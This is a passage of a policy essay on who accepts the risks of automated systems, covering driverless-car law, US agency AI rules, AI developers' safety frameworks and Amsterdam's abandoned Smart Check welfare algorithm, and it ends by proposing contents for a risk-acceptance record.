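Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers write the safety principles for driverless cars, but Parliament set the minimum standard that the principles must aim for. Ministers must consult business, road-user and road-safety groups, and put the principles before Parliament. The Act also largely protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself. This fits Thoma's view that the car acts for society, since the person inside doesn't set the standard or take the blame. Pedestrians can't veto the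 standard, but they can vote against a government that sets it too low.

US federal agencies have more freedom over the AI they use themselves. The White House budget office's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and assess its impact. It must then monitor the system, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. It must also consult users and the public, and stop using any system that doesn't comply.

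An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons and report the waiver to the budget office. As with the military's programme managers, the weakness is that the person who accepts the risk works for the organisation that wants the system. The written waiver at least lets outsiders find out who decided and why.

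### Who decides at the leading AI companies

No regulator sets a maximum accident rate for the most capable AI models. The developers set their own thresholds, and the frameworks they published in 2025 name the people who decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. At Google DeepMind, internal councils must find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability goes on general release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular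 use.

These procedures are better than leaving the decision to whoever runs the launch, because they make clear who is responsible and give safety staff a formal way to reach senior leadership. But everyone with a vote works for the company or sits on its board, and the company can rewrite the framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

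Ziosi and colleagues find that developers apply their thresholds differently. Meta uses them to decide when to stop development or withhold a release, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use them to decide when to strengthen safeguards. Many developers leave out a safety margin for errors in their tests. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they should include one and explain why they went ahead with a release.

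The frameworks also tend to judge each risk separately. Suppose a developer accepts ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one such accident is about 10%, and nobody has decided whether that combined risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know much less about how companies approve models for internal use than for public release, although the most advanced systems often run inside the company first.

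### Outside auditors and government approval

An auditor can test whether a company followed its own rules and whether its evidence supports its claims, but can't give the company the right to impose the remaining risk. If the company meets a lenient threshold, even a perfect auditor would conclude that it had complied.

A government could take over part of the decision, either by giving itself the power to block a dangerous model or by requiring its approval before any release. If the government can only block, the company accepts the risk unless officials find a problem in time, so a slow regulator makes release more likely. If the company needs approval, it has to wait until the regulator decides. Requiring approval therefore makes more sense for harms that nobody can reverse. For harms that appear quickly and can be repaired, a power to block may protect people with less loss to those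 who would benefit from the system.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Public bodies can also accept risks badly, even when they take great care. Amsterdam's Smart Check was an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications the city should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the model and its data, and the Pulitzer Center published their account as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

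The city began designing the system in 2019. At the time, caseworkers flagged suspicious applications, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and an investigation can delay money that an applicant needs. Officials hoped that an algorithm would flag fewer people and find more applications with serious errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the system could keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

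The team took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and checked whether different groups were equally likely to be wrongly investigated. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

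The Participation Council, a committee of 15 people including benefit recipients and advocates, represents the people whose applications Smart Check would score. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. The members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but they still opposed the system itself. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with it.

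In May 2022, tests showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team then tested the caseworkers' decisions in the same way and found the opposite bias, against Dutch nationals and women. It reweighted the cases in the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests also suggested that the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

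The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start a live pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. The pilot ran from April to July, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The algorithm and a human caseworker both assessed each of the nearly 1,600 applications.

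Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. It also became biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

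The pilot tested the claimed benefit on a limited number of people, and someone accountable to the elected council ended it when the benefit failed to appear, which is how a pilot should work. On the evidence available, the city was right to stop. But stopping also meant accepting a harm, because the city returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Nobody seems to have justified the remaining harm in the way the city had tried to justify harm from the algorithm.

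The results also don't prove that the Participation Council should have had a veto. Its main objection was to profiling applicants at all, which would have applied equally to an accurate model. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said the council had always regarded the existing process as discriminatory too. But the council's warning about bias was well founded, and the expert bodies that approved the project had not prevented the problem.

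### How much say the public should have

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against having the people affected take part in every decision about AI. He argues that many uses of AI don't need a special democratic mandate, because they don't exercise the kind of public power that requires one. He also thinks that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, such as parliaments and regulators. Participation takes time and money, which favours people who have both. Participants may overlook moral problems that don't concern them, and discussing an algorithm with them does little to correct the injustices that led people to demand a say. Himmelreich would rather make the public bodies that already make decisions more democratic.

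His argument about public power doesn't help Amsterdam's officials, because a welfare office can delay a person's income and search their home, and so needs a good answer when asked who authorised it. The argument is stronger for the video service, which hardly needs a citizens' panel to choose between two orders of cookery clips.

The point about duplication fits Smart Check better. Amsterdam already had an elected council that could have debated whether to profile applicants, but officials told it about the project only after years of work. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling are justified. An earlier council vote might have done more good than another meeting with the committee, and it would also have given taxpayers and other residents a voice. But elected members can misjudge how a policy feels to those who depend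 on it, as the research on trust among benefit recipients suggests, so they should hear recipients' evidence before they decide.

Officials can also use participation to collect approval for a decision they have already made. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed consultation as tokenism if it gave people a hearing but no assurance that it would affect the result. The Participation Council had somewhat more influence than that, since it changed the variables in the model, but it could not stop the pilot from going ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a notice published after the project ended, credited the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. That sentence does not mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

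De Koning doubted that the whole committee would ever have supported Smart Check. He may have been right, but a consultation can be useful even when agreement is impossible. If the city regarded refusal as unreasonable from the start, it should have told the members which decisions were still open.

The military's rule offers a middle course between only hearing people's objections and giving everyone a veto. Its users' representative can withhold agreement to a serious risk. Under a similar rule, if a body like the Participation Council objected to a project, officials would have to take it to the elected council, with the objection attached, before testing it on anyone. The elected council could still approve the pilot, but it would have to do so openly and give its reasons. This would take time, so the procedure should apply only to serious harms to people who can't refuse the system.

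### What an acceptance record should contain

Whoever makes the decision should leave a record that others can check. MIL-STD-882E requires this record to include the hazard, the estimated risk before and after safeguards, proof that the safeguards work and each formal acceptance. The government also keeps the system's configuration details for as long as the system exists. Barrett and colleagues recommend recording the options a developer considered and its reasons for choosing among them. They would publish much of this but share sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, only with auditors and similar bodies.

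Neither source describes a complete record for a side-effect like lost sleep. The example below is for the video service, after it has stopped autoplay at midnight.

| Entry | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Harm | On a typical night, about 2,000 of our two million viewers lose an hour's sleep. People with insomnia lose the most. |
| Evidence | In an eight-week randomised trial, we found no serious illness among 25,000 viewers with autoplay. This rules out only rates above about 1 in 8,000. |
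| Rejected alternative | Requiring a tap after every third clip would halve the loss and reduce viewing by two minutes a day. |
| Dissent | Our sleep adviser and four of six panel members with insomnia wanted the tap. Their statement is attached. |
| Decider | The head of product, by name, under limits that the board approved on a stated date. |
| Expiry | Six months after release. Autoplay switches off unless the decider renews the acceptance. |
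| Events that reopen the decision | Reported sleep falls by another five minutes, a manufacturer puts the feed on its lock screen, or a doctor links a serious illness to night-time viewing. |

The entry on dissent should quote the objectors directly, because a manager can summarise "stop this" as "valuable input". One person, not a committee, should make the decision, so that nobody can later say it belonged to someone else. The record should also state where that person's authority comes from. The head of product could reasonably accept a mild, reversible loss that viewers know about and can avoid. That approval would not be enough for harm to the man in the clip, whose protection should depend on limits set outside the company.

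An expiry date requires the company to produce fresh evidence or lose the feature, so an acceptance doesn't last just because nobody has had time to question it. A shorter period suits a model that retrains every night, while a system that rarely changes could have a longer one. If switching a system off would be dangerous, as it might be for hospital equipment, expiry should instead send the decision to a more senior authority.

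The events that reopen a decision must be ones that someone already measures. A condition such as "if significant harm emerges" would let the company argue about what counts as significant, whereas a five-minute fall in reported sleep leaves less room for argument. The list should also include favourable developments, such as a new safeguard that would remove the harm cheaply, because a risk that was reasonable to accept last year may no longer be necessary.

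Somebody also has to correct the record when the facts change. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than a member of staff at judging which applications deserve investigation. The city's own pilot had contradicted that claim two years earlier.
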